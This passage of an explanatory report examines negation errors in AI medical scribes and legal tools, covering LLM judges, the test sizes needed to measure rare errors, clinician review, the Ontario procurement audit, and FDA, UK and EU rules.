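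The researchers instead built their own key from the transcripts. They tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had a list of the facts, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts. This check avoids the circularity because the list existed before any model read the consultations.

### Language models as judges of notes

Having doctors check every test note is too expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model as a *judge* that reads each note and its source and reports problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes this as a way to evaluate far more text, not as a replacement for clinicians.

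Some of the reported agreement between automated judges and clinicians is high. *Artificial Authority*, another review, describes a judge that rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a doctor. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians on answers to patients' questions about surgery.

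Neither figure is very informative about rare errors. If one note in 24 contains a reversal, as in the strict count of three commercial scribes, a judge that misses every reversal still agrees with a perfect checker on 96% of notes.

Fox and colleagues tested judges on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. A judge succeeded if it gave the flawed note a lower score, so guessing would succeed half the time. Eight versions of a simple judge succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs when the error was added or altered text, but on 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. A judge therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting reversals and unsupported denials, which are added or altered text. Omitted denials are missing facts, on which these judges did little better than chance.

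The researchers suggest that asking a model whether anything is missing from a note gives it no text to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note included each one.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, score from 0 to 10, eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
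| Simple judge, yes or no, eight attempts | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check for each listed fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods are clearly better but still miss most omissions. Their results are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the rules for raising a flag after seeing the data. All the methods did badly when a note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

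MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, tests whether a model can find a planted error without seeing a source. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (*MEDEC*, 2024) found that doctors did better than the models of the time. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026), GPT-5 judged 66.9% of the test texts correctly with a standard prompt and 78.5% after software had repeatedly rewritten the prompt. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%. On the real hospital notes in the test, GPT-5 scored 72.9% with the rewritten prompt, and both doctors scored at least 76%.

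MEDEC's five kinds of error concern diagnoses, treatments and infections, and none is a negation error. Even if one were, the test could hardly reveal a false "denies black stools", because it gives no source to check the statement against.

A judge's false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Fox and colleagues ran their best simple judge on 300 MEDEC texts, and it found 51% of the errors while flagging 10% of the correct texts. If a judge did equally well on reversals, and 42 of 1,000 notes contained one, it would flag about 21 of those notes and about 96 of the others. Fewer than one in five flagged notes would contain a reversal, and the judge would miss about 21 reversals.

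### How many notes a test needs

Contrast pairs show which errors a system makes, but not how often it makes them in practice, because difficult cases are far more common in the pairs than in ordinary work. To measure the rate, someone has to check a sample of ordinary notes.

Suppose a system makes a negation error in a share *p* of its notes. The chance that *n* notes contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester finds no error in *n* notes, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance equals 5%:

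- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that fewer than one note in 1,000 has an error, a tester needs about 3,000 notes with no errors. If one note has an error, the tester needs about 4,700 in total.

Most published tests are far smaller. Asgari and colleagues judged each version of their scribe on 25 notes. Even if the doctors had found no false negations in those notes, the true rate could still have been as high as 11% of notes. A system that makes a false negation in one of every 28 notes has a 40% chance of making none in 25 notes.

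The calculation also assumes that the notes are independent. Fox and colleagues' 565 notes came from only 142 consultations, and one difficult conversation can cause the same error in several products. Testers should therefore count consultations rather than notes.

The checker must also find every error. If it finds only half of them, a tester with 3,000 notes and no detected errors can conclude only that the rate is below about one in 500, and would need 6,000 such notes to conclude that it is below about one in 1,000. The result applies only to the model version that produced the notes, and a model can change while its name stays the same.

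## Human review, monitoring and regulation

Testing before release leaves some negation errors, so hospitals and law firms rely on a professional to read and sign each draft. This safeguard depends on how often the reader notices errors. If an AI scribe makes a negation error in a share *r* of its drafts and doctors miss the error in a share *m* of those, then a share *r* × *m* of the signed notes contain one.

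The strict count of three commercial scribes found a reversal in one draft note in 24 (*r* = 1/24). In the audit of emergency department discharge drafts, one of six doctors failed to remove a mention of a splint that nobody had applied, which suggests that doctors miss one error in six (*m* = 1/6). At these rates, one signed note in 144 would contain a reversal, or nearly one a week for a doctor who sees 25 patients a day. The estimate of *m* is little more than a guess, since it comes from six doctors and one draft, and it is probably too low for false denials.

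### Checking a denial from memory

A doctor who reads "denies chest pain" in a draft note has to remember, without help from the draft, whether chest pain came up and what the patient answered. A doctor who has forgotten the conversation may still notice a misspelled drug name, but an unsupported denial looks like the lines around it.

The delay before a doctor checks the draft therefore matters. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They usually assessed a draft on the day of the visit, but the median gap between the visit and the assessment was 3.9 hours. A doctor who sees three patients an hour would have seen about a dozen others by then.

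The doctors assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe drafted.

| Problem | Notes | Share of the 356 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% |
| Real information included by accident or credited to the wrong person | 33 | 9.3% |
| Any error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected | 19 | 5.3% |

Each doctor judged draft notes from their own visits without a transcript, so the figures cover only errors they noticed. The participants were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested.

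The scribe's vendor also measured how much doctors changed the drafts. Across the 960 notes with individual figures, the median change was 9% of the words, and doctors left 143 notes (15%) untouched. The untouched notes could all have been correct, since doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they assessed. But individual doctors' average change ranged from 2% to 69% of the words, too wide a range for draft quality alone to explain. Some doctors probably checked more closely than others, or cared more about style.

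Researchers suggest monitoring the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all, because a change could mean that doctors have become less careful. This is easy to do but reveals little about negation errors, since adding a missing "no" to a 300-word note changes only about 0.3% of it, far less than rewriting a paragraph for style.

### What British family doctors report

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025 through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for UK doctors. Of these, 141 were using an AI scribe, and 86% of those 141 used Heidi Health.

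Among the users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. Most saw more than 25 patients a day, so a doctor with that error rate would have to correct roughly three to eight documents daily. About 41% corrected nearly all their documents, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. The survey can't show whether the second group had better drafts or checked them less.

Most users considered the errors unimportant, but 14% described them as significant to critical. Among users, 38% reported more errors when several people were in the room, 35% when the patient had a complex history and 31% when the patient's first language wasn't English. False denials are a particular risk in such visits, because the scribe has to match each "no" to the right question and speaker. One doctor wrote that the notes failed to capture "the uncertainty and art of general practice".

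The survey had no separate question about negation, and all its figures rely on doctors' own estimates. Blease and colleagues treat the respondents as a convenience sample that may overrepresent doctors who are comfortable with technology. Like the Davis pilot, the survey can't count errors that doctors missed.

### Why doctors edit the drafts

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge's AI scribe. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties. The researchers showed them examples of edits and asked what had motivated such changes.

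Omitted denials were one reason clinicians edited the AI drafts. Several had asked about a symptom or a past cancer, heard "no", and found nothing about it in the draft. One said that their edits to the patient's history usually added negatives the AI had missed. Another complained that after the question "Do you have black stool?" the draft said "black stool" when it should have said "patient denies melena". The researchers class this as a complaint about professional wording, but if the draft also left out the patient's "no", it reversed the patient's answer.

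Clinicians also edited drafts to restore lost uncertainty. One said that a spoken "possibly" became definite in the draft, and another that a diagnosis appeared as confirmed before the confirming tests had been done. Sometimes they also made a negative statement less definite. Instead of writing that a patient did not have lupus, one had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. A checker who compared that note with the recording might count the deliberate edit as an error.

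The study lists missing details and overconfident statements among the reasons for editing, but it has no separate entry for invented denials. Such denials may have been rare, or the clinicians may have missed them. The interviews don't show which. They also cover only one hospital system and one product, and mostly frequent users.

The clinicians' own remedies mainly help with omissions. Some now say findings aloud, such as "lungs are clear", or summarise the visit at the end. A spoken summary also gives the patient a chance to object to a false denial before it reaches the note. However, it takes time, and Guo and colleagues warn that more medical language during the visit may confuse patients.

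### What silence in feedback shows

Many AI scribes let doctors comment on a draft in the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed such comments at the University of California, San Francisco, from June 2024 to October 2025. The data covered 50,123 visits to 470 doctors. Only 55 of the doctors commented, on 467 visits (0.93%), and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments, nearly a third.

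After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers sorted the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, 72 comments, was about wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 37 were about statements credited to the wrong person or similar confusions. No group was specific to negation, although a false denial could fall under several of them.

A visit without a comment could mean any of four things:

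- The draft was correct.
- The doctor corrected an error without reporting it.
- The doctor noticed an error but left it because it seemed harmless.
- The doctor didn't notice the error.

The data look the same in all four cases. Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of feedback doesn't mean a lack of safety concerns, since doctors may fix errors without reporting them. If this scribe made reversals at the strict rate of one in 24 notes, the 50,123 visits would have produced about 2,100 reversals, over four times the total number of comments. That rate comes from other products, so the calculation illustrates how large the gap could be and doesn't estimate this scribe's errors.

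The comments show that some kinds of error occur in real visits, not only in simulations. A sudden rise in complaints from the same doctors could also point to a faulty update. But the 49,656 visits without comments don't count as an error-free sample when calculating how many notes a test needs, because that calculation assumes that someone checked every note.

### The Ontario audit

Ontario, Canada, has a list of approved AI scribes that doctors can buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had chosen them. Every bidder received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and submitted its scribe's notes. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings.

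All 20 approved products had made errors.

| Error in the test notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missing details about mental health in both tests | 6 |

The audit's examples of invented content include a negation error. At least one product wrote "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. The auditor doesn't count unsupported denials like this separately, so the findings don't show how common they are.

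The test had little influence on which products the agency approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors ran the recordings on their own premises. The vendors had to declare that the notes were unedited, but the auditor points out that they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

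Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The test doesn't show that a false statement reached a signed note, but it does show what these scribes produced for review. The evaluators could check that output against recordings, whereas a doctor in a clinic has only memory.

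The auditor recommended a minimum accuracy score and a feature that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to minimum scores but refused to give accuracy more weight, and promised only to look into whether mandatory confirmation was feasible. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, some doctors who use scribes argue that the press concentrated on the wrong finding and that the main problem was the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements about their own products.

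### US rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on which decision support falls outside those rules. The agency revised it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. It is final but not legally binding. Under a law of 2016, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

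1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion makes human review a condition for avoiding regulation. The FDA recommends that developers name the data their software uses, describe how they validated the software, and have its output show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Showing missing data would help if a note didn't mention black stools, because the software could flag the gap. It would fail if a scribe had wrongly written "denies black stools", because the field would look complete and a doctor who reviewed the basis for the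 recommendation would find the false denial there.

The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional lacks time to review the software's reasoning. A program that recommends emergency stroke treatment would probably count as a device. The agency bases this partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from a law firm that advises software developers, objects that the FDA supports this concern with only a 2004 aerospace conference paper. More recent evidence is consistent with the concern. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations.

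The agency also gives the example of software that reads a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnosis. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such a tool if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft, and the tool relies on accepted sources and doesn't analyse the image itself. Such a tool could turn "no evidence of dissection" into a dissection. The FDA recommends describing validation results for decision support software, but its recommendations don't include a count of negation errors.

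The FDA's position on the full range of AI scribes remains unsettled. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the agency has treated some documentation software as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) summarises two of its ideas. The first is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The second is monitoring after release, which may have to cover both the product and the general model it is built on. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA intends to use them for future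 guidance. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Rules in the UK and the EU

NHS England has gone further on scribes. In April 2025 it told hospitals and other National Health Service (NHS) organisations to use only scribes registered with the UK's medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. The Ontario audit cites the guidance as an example of how to reduce errors and says vendors must also meet clinical requirements on accuracy. The audit mentions no requirement to count false denials. Registration doesn't provide a count either, because makers of ordinary Class I devices declare for themselves that they meet the rules.

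The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, so a simple AI scribe may not qualify. Software is also high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. This category doesn't include a private law firm's research tool.

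The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Makers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify which kinds of error they must report, so a maker could give a single overall score that hides a weakness on negation or exceptions.

Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to court software from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

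### Lawyers' duty to verify

Courts hold lawyers responsible for checking the filings they sign. A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports the argument. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association advised in July 2024 that lawyers must verify an AI tool's output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. In England, the High Court stated in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources.

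All of these duties apply when an AI tool misses an exception, since advice that omits one is wrong. But looking up the provision that the AI cites may not reveal the exception, and reading the rest of the law uses up some of the time the AI saved. The duties also don't require anyone to report or count the exceptions that AI tools miss, so courts and bar associations can't use them to learn how common the error is.

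### Is review enough?

One argument that review is enough is that doctors have always been responsible for their notes, whoever typed them. In 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), Minister Crawford says practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Some evidence supports this view. Doctors in all four studies caught errors and corrected many of them, and 55% of the British users rated the AI's notes better than standard ones. Notes written without AI also contain errors, so a reviewed draft could be the better record even if some false denials remain.

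This side favours measures that make review more careful, including training, a standard checklist of what to verify, and the mandatory confirmation that the Ontario auditor recommends. A confirmation button makes clear who is responsible, but a doctor can press it without remembering whether anyone mentioned fever.

The opposing argument is that the people responsible for review lack the means to do it. Doctors who check from memory are least reliable on what the patient denied, and they didn't choose the model and may not learn when it changes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. These groups have an interest in avoiding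 liability, and vendors have an interest in leaving it with doctors. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of submissions from patients, providers and companies.

The disagreement depends largely on *m*, the share of errors that reviewers overlook, which none of the four studies measured. A hospital could measure it safely in simulated visits by planting false denials in the drafts, giving the drafts to doctors after a realistic delay and counting the false denials that remain after signing. If doctors removed nearly all of them, review would be enough for this kind of error. Current evidence favours the sceptics on denials in particular, because doctors have little to check them against.

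### Recordings, links and retests

Doctors could properly check a note that a patient denied a symptom if they had a record of the conversation. One option is to keep the recording at least until the doctor signs the note. Keeping it longer would also let auditors check a random sample of notes, including those nobody complained about. But keeping recordings puts patients' privacy at risk. In 2024 an unapproved AI tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Of the 20 vendors on Ontario's approved list, 11 had submitted no outside security audit or certificate.

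Few doctors have time to replay a whole visit, so a scribe can also link each sentence of the note to the part of the transcript that supports it. These links are more useful for catching some errors than others.

| Error in the draft | What the doctor finds by following the link |
|---|---|
| Reversal: "reports chest pain" | The patient's "no" |
| Unsupported denial: "no fever" | No supporting passage, so the sentence should have no link |
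| Omitted denial of fainting | Nothing, because the draft has no sentence to link |
| Missed exception in a legal answer | A genuine rule, correctly quoted, without the exception |

Links are most useful for catching unsupported denials, because a doctor who has forgotten the conversation can still notice a missing link. To catch omitted denials, the software would have to show which of the patient's answers the note leaves out.

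A link to a source passage can also be wrong. If the same model writes the sentence and picks the passage, it may link "denies chest pain" to the doctor's question even though nobody answered it. In the interpreter study, a link from the false denial of black stools to the doctor's English question and the patient's "no" would seem to confirm the denial. Links also can't reveal an error in the transcript, such as a missing "uh-uh", unless the doctor can play the recording.

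Individual doctors cannot track changes in the software, so the hospital would need to retest it. It would have to do this on a schedule as well as after announced updates, because results can change while a model's name stays the same. The hospital could keep a fixed set of simulated recordings, including symptoms that a patient denies, questions that nobody answers and symptoms that nobody mentions. After each run, it would count reversals, unsupported denials and omitted denials separately. The set would be too small to measure rare errors, but if the scribe failed on a recording it used to handle correctly, the hospital would have reason to investigate.
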